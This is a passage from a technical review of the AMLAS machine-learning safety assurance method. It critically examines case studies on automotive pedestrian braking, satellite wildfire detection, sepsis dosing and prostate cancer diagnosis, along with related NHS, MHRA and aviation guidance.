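The safety cage also supports the claims in the Stage 6 argument that the system detects the model's errors and responds to them acceptably. When it detects an error, the system leaves the braking to the driver. This deals with ghost braking but not with missed pedestrians, because the anomaly detector runs only after the pedestrian detector has reported a pedestrian.

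The team's log of erroneous behaviour includes SMIRK's trouble detecting pedestrians who are partly outside the camera's view, whom it missed in 22% of such verification images. The safety cage cannot catch these misses, so the driver is the only safeguard. Relying on the driver may be acceptable for a driver-assistance system, but a safety case for a driverless car could not use the same argument.

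### Driving tests in the simulator

The team then tested the whole system, including the radar and brakes. It selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, speed and direction with the car's speed and distance. It chose another 13 from 324 combinations for the geometric shapes. It then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

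SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a geometric shape. Borg and colleagues report that the repeated tests also succeeded.

The two collisions do not violate the safety requirement, which requires SMIRK only to start braking, not to stop in time. In one, a pedestrian 15 metres away stepped towards the car, which slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second (58 km/h). The pedestrian's running left less time to brake, but full braking should still have slowed the car noticeably, so a reviewer would want to know why it did not.

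The 25 pedestrian scenarios also don't include every pair of values, although the team says they do. Six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. For example, no scenario has the child walking straight towards the car.

The gap in the tests with shapes is more serious. The plan included stationary objects and objects that start on the road, but the 13 scenarios contain neither. SMIRK was never tested on a cone standing in the road, which drivers see far more often than a cone moving across it.

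### Combining AMLAS with ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera and computer can work as designed while the detector misses a pedestrian in unusual clothes. SOTIF includes foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

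Under ISO 21448, engineers specify the system, analyse its risks and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that could lead to dangerous behaviour. If a risk is unacceptable, they change the design and try again. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Any they find become known scenarios for the next round. The process ends when the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

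The SMIRK team used this process to find the hazards and write the system safety requirement, which is the starting point for AMLAS. The team then followed AMLAS to specify the data, train and test the detector, and build the argument. When tests revealed a weakness, the team changed the system and returned to the requirements, as is normal in both methods.

Borg and colleagues found ISO 21448 and AMLAS compatible and needed both. ISO 21448 covers the sensors, algorithms and brakes together, but companies have to work out for themselves what evidence a learned component needs. AMLAS describes that evidence in detail and requires a separate analysis of the whole system. Paterson and colleagues agree that AMLAS needs to be combined with wider safety guidance, and name ISO 21448 as one example.

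The two together do not cover everything. RISE, which maintains the SMIRK code, explains that the project followed the 2019 preliminary version of ISO 21448 and assumed compliance with ISO 26262. The search for unknown scenarios was also necessarily limited, because the simulated road contains only what somebody has scripted. The team plans to try automated searches for difficult scenarios, but these could still find only what the simulator can produce.

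### How far "safe" reaches

SMIRK's safety claim is about driving in the simulator, so simulated tests are fair evidence for it. RISE tells users never to put SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The results are much weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on real roads. Little changes in the images besides the clouds and the scripted figures and shapes, and the car stood still while the team recorded the data. Real roads have animals, litter, shadows and signs that a detector might mistake for people. The team says that how to specify such negative examples in simulated data is still an open question.

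The radar is also a weak point, because all pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share a simplified one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

The safety case may not even carry over to another simulator. Members of the team had earlier found that very similar driving tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. They expect SMIRK's requirements to apply to a real car, but say the data and deployment stages would have to change the most, which means much of the evidence would be new.

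SMIRK is therefore stronger evidence that engineers can follow AMLAS than that doing so makes a system safe. The team completed all six stages, but in the finished safety case they accepted a result that violates one of their own requirements. Outsiders can find this mistake because the team published all its thresholds and results, which few companies do.

### What the team learned

Even this very simple system needed a large safety case. The work was part of a two-year project, but Borg and colleagues do not report how many hours the work took. The developers of AMLAS gave them an interactive workshop, which other users may not get.

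The team's main criticism of the guidance is that it is general and leaves many details to the user. Measurement caused particular confusion. The team counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A box below this threshold counts as a false positive, even if it covers part of a pedestrian and the car would be right to brake. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on such definitions and recommends teaching them to everyone on a project.

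The team also had to make a judgement about safety when choosing the best model. YOLO's standard score gives 90% of its weight to a measure that rewards closely fitting boxes. The team replaced this score with average precision at an intersection over union of 0.5, because reviewers would find a single simple measure easier to interpret. To avoid extra complexity, the team left fairness and performance on small pedestrians out of the score.

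The team built a prototype before starting either safety process and found that this sped up the later work. Legal concerns slowed the work. The companies were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who contributed what. This makes the safety case harder to audit, although the paper does identify who led development and verification.

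### Other automotive work

*SMIRK*, a 2022 companion paper by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, offers the system to researchers who want to study testing, requirements or verification. Borg and colleagues suggest extending it to harder driving conditions, moving it to other simulators and attacking it with manipulated images. No version of the safety case for a real car appears to have been published.

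Paterson and colleagues describe SMIRK as impartial evidence of the benefits and limitations of AMLAS. SMIRK is more independent than York's own examples, but because of the workshop, it does not show how well a team would manage with the guidance alone.

More recent automotive research has concentrated on parts of a safety case rather than a complete one. The lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, which includes authors from York, examines how to write traceable ML safety requirements.

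*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for its limited tool support. In SMIRK, for example, a simple automatic check could have caught the mismatch between the 1% limit in the requirements and the 3% limit in the test report.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) supports the SMIRK team's decision to combine methods. It argues that AI components in cars need functional safety, SOTIF and AI-specific standards together, even when ISO 26262 classes the components as needing only ordinary quality management. The paper's case studies show that weaknesses in the perception of these components can also make a car behave dangerously.

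## Aerospace application: a satellite wildfire alert system

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed space application of AMLAS. It applies the method to a neural network that looks for wildfires from orbit. SMIRK came from a team outside York, but Hawkins and Picardi both helped write AMLAS. They worked with Craft Prospect, a space engineering company in Glasgow, and York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded the work. The study therefore shows how AMLAS's developers meant people to use it, but it is not an independent test of the method.

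The team calls this the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component. SMIRK's 2022 safety case has at least as good a claim to that description, because it includes a deployment argument and its data are public.

### How the satellites would raise an alert

Emergency services can already get fire alerts from NASA's FIRMS. Its satellites return to a given place every 14 hours to two days, and reporting a fire takes another three hours. In the worst case, a fire could burn for about 51 hours before anyone received an alert.

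Hawkins and colleagues propose using eight CubeSats (small, cheap satellites of a standard size) orbiting at an altitude of 450 kilometres. The satellites would monitor Oregon first.

CubeSats have little power and a slow radio link. One image is 20.4 MB, so a satellite could send only about 30 during an eight-minute pass over the ground station. A text alert is 5 kB, and 30 alerts would take 0.12 seconds to send. The neural network therefore runs on the satellite, which sends the place and time of each fire before any other data. The ground station is at the far end of the region, so the satellite reaches it soon after photographing the last fires. The fire service or other responsible authority then decides how to respond.

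### From two hazards to the ML safety requirements

The system safety analysis found two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist.

| Hazard | System safety requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate a fire to within 200 metres | MLSR1: Mark no point six pixels or more outside the real fire |
| Missed fire | Inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting | None |
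| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the fires the camera captures | MLSR2: Identify 95% of real fires that meet a standard threshold for satellite data |
| False alert | Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month | MLSR3: Report a fire where there is none no more than 52 times a month |

A fourth requirement, MLSR4, extends the other three across different types of land, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

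The team took the 95% and the 52 from the performance of FIRMS. An existing service is a sensible benchmark, but the 52 false alerts are for the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month. Oregon makes up about 2.6% of the country's area, so an even share would be one or two false alerts a month. Oregon has more fires than most states, but 52 is still far too lenient. False alerts can send crews away from real fires, and the team also worries that operators who receive too many will ignore them or switch the system off.

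The team did not allocate the three-hour limit to the network, reasoning that meeting it depends on how often the satellites pass and how fast they communicate. But the network's scope excludes night, so if a fire starts at nine in the evening, the network cannot be relied on to report it until morning. The safety case for the whole system would have to include another way of detecting such fires.

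### Landsat images and automatic labels

Hawkins (2023), in *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management*, says the safety requirements and the data are the most challenging parts of assuring machine learning. The safety requirement MLSR4 covers 1,800 combinations of five types of land, three fire sizes, two intensities, five cloud levels, three times of day and four seasons. Under the data requirements, the data must include examples of each.

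The developers used images from Landsat 8, an American Earth-observation satellite. Most came from a large public collection covering South America in 2018. They chose areas from this collection, including Chile and Argentina, because these have temperate rainforest. They kept three of the ten spectral bands (blue and two in the short-wave infrared) and cut the images into tiles of 48 × 48 pixels.

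The paper does not report how many images there are for each combination. Some combinations must be missing, because Landsat 8 always passes over a given place at about the same time in the morning and so cannot supply the early-morning and late-afternoon images that MLSR4 calls for.

The data must also match the resolution of the CubeSats' camera. A Landsat pixel covers 30 metres, so the team converted 200 metres to six pixels. But the paper gives the camera's best resolution as 10 metres, at which a fire would be three times as many pixels wide as it was in training. The team reports checking the data's image size and spectral bands but does not mention resolution.

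An algorithm, not a person, labelled the fires, using seven spectral bands and other information about each image. Tests against these labels therefore measure how well the network agrees with the algorithm, which may sometimes be wrong about what was burning on the ground. The team compared some labels with ordinary visible images, found a few errors, and called this an acceptable limitation of large datasets. It also warned that the algorithm might mistake intense heat in cities for fire.

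### In-house tests

The developers chose U-Net, a type of neural network that labels every pixel, in this case as fire or not fire. Their first version worked on tiles of 128 × 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. Smaller tiles gave the model more examples of fires cut off at the edge of an image, which would be common in orbit.

They tested the final network on 1,000 labelled tiles and reported eight missed fires and no false alarms. They concluded that the network had found 99.2% of fires, but they divided the eight misses by all 1,000 tiles, including any without a fire. If only half the tiles contained a fire, the figure would be 98.4%, still well above the required 95%.

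The result for false alerts is much weaker. The developers counted a false alert only if the intersection over union for the "not fire" pixels fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 of them (about two hectares) as fire in a tile with no fire without this counting as a false alert. The developers also chose the threshold after analysing the scores.

Even with a stricter threshold, 1,000 tiles would be too few. If a network makes no false detections in 1,000 independent tiles, we can be 95% confident only that its false-detection rate is below about three in 1,000. One camera frame contains about 1,450 tiles, so the network could still average four false alerts per frame.

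### Verification finds a problem with cities

People from another organisation collected the verification images. They chose temperate rainforest in New Zealand, farmland in North Dakota, Greater Tokyo, industrial areas of New England and grassland on the Canadian Prairies. The developers did not know which images contained fires.

Every urban image failed, with large numbers of false detections. The independent verification therefore found a problem that the in-house tests had missed. The labels are an obvious possible cause, since the network may have learned from the algorithm's labels that hot buildings are fires, but Tokyo may also look unlike anything in the training data. Removing the doubtful urban labels and retraining would help to distinguish these explanations.

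The team responded that the safety case should record cities as a limitation of use. This discloses the problem but does not solve it, because MLSR4 still includes urban land and Oregon has cities. If the satellites ignore cities, they will miss the fires that threaten the most people, but if they cover cities, they may send the fire service many false alerts. The engineers need to go back to Stage 1 and decide what other system will detect urban fires.

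One other image failed because the network put the fire in the wrong place. The team was still investigating the cause, so nobody could say when the error might happen again.

The successful tests also leave gaps. The network is meant to detect fires at least 30 metres across, but the verifiers tested it only on fires smaller than 30 metres or larger than 100, and none in between, even though the system's purpose is to catch fires while they are small. The verifiers also used FIRMS records to find images with fires, so the test cannot show whether the network would find fires that FIRMS misses.

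The verifiers also used few images. They varied the land type, fire size (small, large or none) and cloud (none, low or high), which gives 45 combinations, 30 of them with a fire. If they used one image for each, they could have had at most 30 successful detections, but showing a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence takes 59 in a row.

### A simulated pass over Oregon

For Stage 6, the team used hardware-in-the-loop simulation, with real Landsat images of Oregon in place of the view from orbit. The team has not put the network on a satellite.

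It had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but the two sets of satellites had photographed Oregon at different times, and fires move. So the team inspected the images by eye. Active fire shows up as bright blue when the infrared bands are displayed, but some pixels were a duller blue, and the team counted the errors under three different rules for these doubtful cases. The network made 921 separate detections:

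| Rule for doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Under all three rules, the network easily met the requirement to find 95% of fires, at least for those that a person can see in the image. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it also met the limit on false alerts under the first two rules but "marginally missed" it under the third.

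That conclusion compares the false alerts in one pass with a monthly limit. Under the critical rule, a single pass produced nearly twice the limit, and under the moderate rule two such passes would exceed it. This may have been a day with unusually many fires, so false alerts as a share of detections are a fairer comparison. The share is about 3% under the moderate rule and 10% under the critical one, compared with about 1% for FIRMS. The network was therefore worse than the existing service unless the team resolved every doubt in its favor.

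The simulation also does not show whether the satellite's computer is fast enough. The network has to process a frame every five seconds, or about 290 tiles per second, but none of the ML safety requirements sets a speed and the paper reports no processing times. Five seconds may also be too long between frames. The satellite moves 35.7 kilometres over the ground in that time, but each image covers only 32.5 × 19.6 kilometres, according to the paper. If these figures are right, the camera would miss a strip at least three kilometres wide between images.

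### The argument and its gaps

The safety argument follows the AMLAS patterns, as in the stop-sign example. The paper supports some of its main claims much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G2.3: The ML safety requirements are correct | A written reason for each one | Weak: the paper reports no expert review or simulation to validate them |
| G3.1: The data are sufficient | Reasons for the data requirements and a review of the data | Partly supported |
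| G4.1: The development is sufficient | In-house test results and the development log | Supported for missed fires, weak for false alerts |
| G5.2: Verification was independent | Another organisation collected the images | Supported |
| G5.3: The network satisfies the requirements on the verification data | Results for each image | False for cities and one other image |
| G6.1: The deployed component is safe | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Undeveloped: the paper presents no deployment argument |

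The team could repair G5.3 by removing cities from the scope and explaining the other failure, but it can't resolve G6.1 until it has a satellite. Hawkins and colleagues plan to develop the deployment argument as the project advances, and to study how changes during operation affect the safety case. They also suggest checking alerts on the ground against other sources and updating the network if it performs poorly.

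### Other uses in space

York's 2025 brochure mentions Craft Prospect and the European Space Agency (ESA), but public documents do not show that ESA has used AMLAS. Murray Ireland, Craft Prospect's head of engineering, co-wrote the wildfire study. Turner reports in *Glasgow SpaceTech Craft Prospect Wins ESA Contract* that the company is developing machine learning to plan spacecraft movements for jobs such as removing debris. The article does not mention AMLAS.

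There is better evidence of interest from Thales Alenia Space, a large satellite manufacturer. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) presents Aerosafe, a method that extends AMLAS to fit European space standards. The standards require formal reviews at set points in a project, and Petrucci says AMLAS does not fully align with them. Aerosafe places the AMLAS activities within these reviews and requires more evidence for more critical software. Basic testing and documentation are enough if a failure could only cause a recoverable problem, but engineers also need formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring if it could kill someone or end the mission.

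Petrucci also lists space radiation, a danger that the wildfire requirements leave out. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory, which could change a network's learned numbers after the network has passed every test. The slides describe the method but not its use on a mission.

ECSS, the organisation behind the standards, published its own guidance, the *Machine learning handbook*, in 2024. The handbook supports the standards but does not replace them. Petrucci says the field still has no universally accepted standard for validating safety-critical machine learning.

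### Nuclear decommissioning and industrial control

York has also applied AMLAS to a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear facilities. The arm would work inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets where people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a laboratory copy with an industrial arm, a two-fingered gripper, two 3D cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets". The arm learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A collaboration that includes the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and Sellafield Ltd funded the work.

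The team analysed how the arm and its software could fail, then wrote safety requirements for tasks such as sorting objects correctly and keeping the glovebox intact. The team assumed that the objects would not be tangled and that nobody would step in to correct the arm. The first assumption may be hard to guarantee in a cabinet full of old equipment.

Because the arm learns in a simulator, the simulator has to meet the data requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which shares authors with the project, explains how the four data properties apply to training in a simulator. The simulator's physics must be accurate, its situations must cover the real environment, and its sensor readings must resemble the real system's. For balance, training must encourage the program to explore and to revisit situations where appropriate.

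In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos were still planning to apply AMLAS more comprehensively to the arm. The reinforcement learning paper followed in July, but it used the simulated delivery vehicle as its example. No completed safety case for the arm appears to be public. UKAEA (2024) describes its work on a "first of a kind" safety case for an autonomous glovebox, but names SACE, York's method for whole systems, as the framework.

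York also names Luffy AI's industrial controllers as a use of AMLAS, but there seems to be no public account of that work.

Paterson and colleagues list aerospace among the fields where engineers have applied AMLAS, but nobody appears to have published a complete AMLAS safety case for an aircraft or a drone.

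## Healthcare applications: sepsis treatment and prostate cancer diagnosis

The two main healthcare applications of AMLAS only advise clinicians, who can reject the advice, whereas SMIRK applies the brakes itself. One recommends drug doses for sepsis, and the other checks prostate biopsies for cancer. Neither has a complete AMLAS safety case. The sepsis study covers part of the development, and the prostate study covers deployment in a hospital.

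### Learning from past treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the right doses. AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends a dose of each.

The sepsis treatment system uses reinforcement learning, which is outside AMLAS's main scope. The delivery vehicle in the AMLAS-RL study was trained in a simulator, but no simulator models sepsis well enough, so the sepsis system was trained on MIMIC-III, a database of American intensive-care records. Engineers can therefore check a fixed data set against the four data properties in Stage 3.

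According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system divides the records of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 groups. It then learns which doses to recommend for each group. The reward depends on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

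### Four unsafe decisions

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to AI Clinician. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers worked together on the requirements. Since experts do not agree on the correct dose, they defined doses that were clearly dangerous. The team considered both overdoses and underdoses of each treatment, and the clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds.

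The pressures in this table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and a low value suggests that the patient needs fluid.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
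| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure of at least 75, central venous pressure of at least 15 and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

By these definitions, clinicians made the wrong decision more than half the time in scenarios A and C. Some of the decisions counted as wrong were probably reasonable. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated if the patient was otherwise fairly well. The records may also include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage.

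To help validate the requirements in Activity 4, clinicians could review a sample of the "unsafe" decisions and count how many were mistakes. If most were reasonable, a system trained with these definitions would learn to avoid good treatment.

### Retraining with penalties

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C. The team then retrained it with a new reward function that deducted 30 points for every decision matching one of the four definitions. The team chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error.

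| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues plot the AI's rates for each scenario but give numbers only for the totals. They report that the retrained version did better than the original in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth.

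The clinicians' four counts in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than their reported total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios and be counted twice, but such a round difference looks more like an arithmetic error. If the total is wrong, the AI's advantage is somewhat larger than reported.

After retraining, AI Clinician still recommended an unsafe dose 18,929 times. The team calls its rules constraints, but they only penalize decisions, and the program may choose a penalized decision if it predicts a better result later. The 750 groups may also be too coarse. Two patients in the same group get the same recommendation, even if only one has dangerously low blood pressure.

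An ordinary program could catch all of these cases, because the definitions use only recorded measurements and doses. It could then block the recommendation and ask the doctor to decide. In AMLAS, this would mean returning to Stage 1 and assigning part of the responsibility for safety to another component.

The test results are also weaker than Stage 5 requires because the team counted the unsafe decisions in the training data. Many data points come from the same patient, so they are not independent and the significance tests overstate the certainty.

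Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without significantly harming performance. On their scale, the estimated value of the AI's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. But these are estimates of what might have happened if doctors had made different decisions, and they depend on the reward function. The team did not assess patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, because the methods for doing so are unreliable. The study shows that penalties can steer the system away from certain doses, but not whether patients would do better.

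The study leaves out data management and deployment testing, as well as hazards such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure. Festor and colleagues describe AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is. The wider field has not advanced much further. In May 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* found that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still came from past records.

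### Software for reading prostate biopsies

The prostate system, Paige Prostate Suite, is a commercial product that three NHS trusts used in the ARTICULATE PRO study. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses its use at one of the trusts. Paterson and colleagues count this as an application of AMLAS, but Jia's team mentions AMLAS only as related work and uses its own method, which is to map the diagnostic pathway, look for hazards, assess the risks and write a safety case.

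The pathway has four main steps:

1. A clinician takes needle biopsies from the prostate, and the laboratory prepares and scans the slides.
2. The software classifies each slide as suspicious or not.
3. If a slide is suspicious, the software marks the most suspicious spot and produces a map that fogs over tissue it considers harmless. It also estimates the length of the tumour and its Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive the cancer looks.
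4. A pathologist examines the slides, can click a button to see the software's results, and makes the diagnosis.

The team considered how each output could be missing, late or wrong, and found eight hazards:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2: It reports cancer on a slide without any | Low | Significant | Moderate |
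| H3: It correctly reports cancer but marks a harmless spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: It correctly reports cancer but the map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: It correctly reports cancer but the map includes harmless tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6: It correctly reports cancer but the map shows only harmless tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7: Its Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
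| H8: Its results arrive late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

An error on one slide does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis, because each patient has several slides. For one patient in the study, the software classified a healthy slide as cancerous, but he had cancer elsewhere in the prostate.

The risk ratings are hard to interpret. H1 has "significant" severity, which means death or permanent harm, but its risk is moderate, which the team defines as possible non-serious injury. The team is also inconsistent about whether the pathologist will catch the software's mistakes. It assumes that the mistake reaches the patient when rating the severity of H1, but rates H3 and H8 as negligible because it expects the pathologist to find the cancer anyway.

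That expectation failed once in an earlier study, when a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer but changed the diagnosis to benign after the software marked a harmless spot. That version of the software had no tissue map. Jia and colleagues think the map now reduces the risk, but say they would have to raise the severity of H3 if pathologists became less vigilant.

### A correct result with an incomplete map

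Accuracy scores can hide hazards such as H4, in which the software correctly reports that a slide contains cancer but its map covers part of the tumour with fog. A test that scores whole slides counts this as a success, but the software calculates the tumour's length from the map and so can underestimate it. Doctors consider the amount of tumour when deciding whether to monitor a cancer instead of treating it, so an underestimate could affect the patient's treatment.

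Paterson and colleagues say that this hazard emerged during deployment and led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis, which they link to Stage 1. Engineers go back this far because testing alone cannot fix a missing requirement. If the allocated requirements concern only whether a slide contains cancer, engineers have no reason to test the map in later stages. They would have to add the map to the component description [D] and decide how much of a tumour it must show.

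The developers trained the detector with the diagnosis for each slide, without outlines of the tumours. To test the map against the new requirement, pathologists would also need to outline the tumours on a sample of slides.

However, Jia and colleagues compared their hazards with the manufacturer's list and classed H4 as a more precise version of an existing hazard, false quantification or grading of cancer. Their examples from the hospital show H2, H3, H5 and H7, but not H4. The manufacturer had added the map to the British and European version before the trial, so a careful analysis of that version could have identified H4 earlier. The map helps to control H3 but creates H4, H5 and H6, so engineers have good reason to repeat the hazard analysis whenever they add a safeguard.

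Connecting the software to the hospital's computers introduced a more specific local risk, that an error could give one patient another's result. The hospital did not want the software to receive patients' identities, so its systems removed them and later matched the results to the right patients. The hospital's IT specialists reduced the risk by creating a unique link for each patient. Each of the three trusts connected the software differently, so an analysis of one does not cover the others.

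### A safety argument still waiting for evidence

The top claim in the hospital's safety argument is that the risks of deploying the software are sufficiently controlled. The team divides this claim by hazard, then by each hazard's causes and their controls. For example, the controls for missed cancer include testing the model, training pathologists and using an additional laboratory stain.

All five claims at the bottom of the argument are undeveloped. Jia and colleagues expected the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' safety teams. They did not have enough operational data to check how often each hazard occurred, so they estimated the probabilities by judgement.

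Some of this evidence may now exist. In July 2026, the University of Oxford announced the results of ARTICULATE PRO in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). Clare Verrill, who led the study and co-wrote the safety case, said the study provided vital evidence that the NHS could introduce the technology safely alongside expert pathologists. A completed version of the safety case does not appear to be public.

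### NHS guidance and the clinical risk standards

NHS Digital and York tested AMLAS against the work of two manufacturers before writing guidance for healthcare. One made software for reading mammograms, and the other predicted which patients were likely to need unplanned care. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports on three one-hour workshops with each manufacturer.

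Both manufacturers understood the need to consider the whole system, but they mostly judged safety by performance scores. Neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from those of the system, as Stages 1 and 2 call for. One said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. According to the University of York, the project found that AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice", which seems to overstate the match. The sample was also very small, and employees of both companies co-wrote the review.

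NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* followed. It is for manufacturers that already know AMLAS, and adds advice on five themes:

| Theme | Example of the advice |
|---|---|
| Whole-system safety | Study the clinical pathway and choose suitable methods for finding hazards |
| Healthcare professionals | Involve them in writing requirements, checking data and testing deployment |
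| Performance and softer requirements | Justify each metric, and consider qualities such as trust and explainability |
| Data | Look for bias, and write a requirement for coping with changes in patient data |
| Live use | Agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it |

The guidance warns manufacturers that a hospital's old records can be biased even if they come from the right patients. It adds that a high overall score is weak evidence of good performance on a rare condition if the data contain few cases of it.

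AMLAS can help manufacturers and hospitals meet two English clinical risk standards. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* says both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Laher and colleagues consider AMLAS compatible with the standards because both require a clinical safety case.

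A manufacturer could therefore include an AMLAS safety case in its DCB0129 documents. The hospital would still need its own safety case under DCB0160, because the manufacturer cannot know exactly how each hospital will use the software. The supplementary guidance mentions neither standard and does not make AMLAS compulsory.

NHS Digital last edited the guidance on 2 February 2023, and this appears to be the latest edition. It uses labels from version 1 of AMLAS, such as [EE] and G6.3, that mean something else in the 2025 version, so manufacturers should use the guidance with version 1 or translate the labels.

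The standards may also change. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that NHS England has asked suppliers and users how to improve them, partly because digital technology is now central to clinical work.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a programme called AI Airlock, where companies explore regulatory problems with the agency and other experts. The summaries of the programme's two main reports do not mention AMLAS, so they are not evidence that the MHRA has adopted it, but they contain useful findings about clinicians as a safeguard.

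In one project, a company monitored the use of AI at two hospital sites and reviewed 180 reports. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), staff at one site relied on the AI too much. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) adds that users may check a system less carefully once they get used to it being right. It therefore warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. The MHRA says this report is not formal guidance. The programme's third phase is funded for three years from April 2026.

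### Where the system ends

Paterson and colleagues observe that healthcare organisations rarely define the boundaries between systems, services and pathways. This makes Stage 1 difficult, because a safe error rate for the software depends on what clinicians do with its results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital can accept missing two of every 1,000 cancers, and that the pathologist always confirms a cancer that the software finds. If the pathologist also finds 96% of the cancers that the software misses, the software can miss 5%, because 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. If the pathologist comes to trust the software and finds only half of the cancers it misses, the same software can miss only 0.4%, which is a requirement more than 12 times stricter.

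The order of work matters too. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Paige's cancer detector for checking a diagnosis that a pathologist has already made, whereas the NHS pathway lets pathologists see the results while they are still examining the slides. They have to click a button to see the results, which may encourage them to form their own opinion first, but they can click it immediately.

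The sepsis study has the same problem. It compares clinicians with AI Clinician, but in a hospital the two would work together. A doctor might reject most of the unsafe recommendations, or might follow one they would never have chosen alone. We cannot tell from the study's totals how often either would happen.

Engineers can at least include the clinicians' expected behaviour in the system description [C] and check during use whether clinicians behave that way. Jia and colleagues recommend recording the AI's results and the pathologists' decisions, with reasons for any disagreement, and auditing the record regularly. If pathologists start correcting the software less often after months of use, the hospital should find out whether the software has improved or the pathologists have become less careful. Agreement could rise in either case, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of the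 slides without seeing the software's answer.

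## AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance for aviation

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its product can fly, whereas a hospital can largely decide for itself how to argue that its software is safe. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the requirements for approval, and it has developed its own approach to machine learning, called learning assurance.

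Aviation has long relied on development assurance. Nobody can test flight software long enough to show that it will almost never fail, so engineers show that they developed it carefully, tracing the code back to its requirements. The process is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm.

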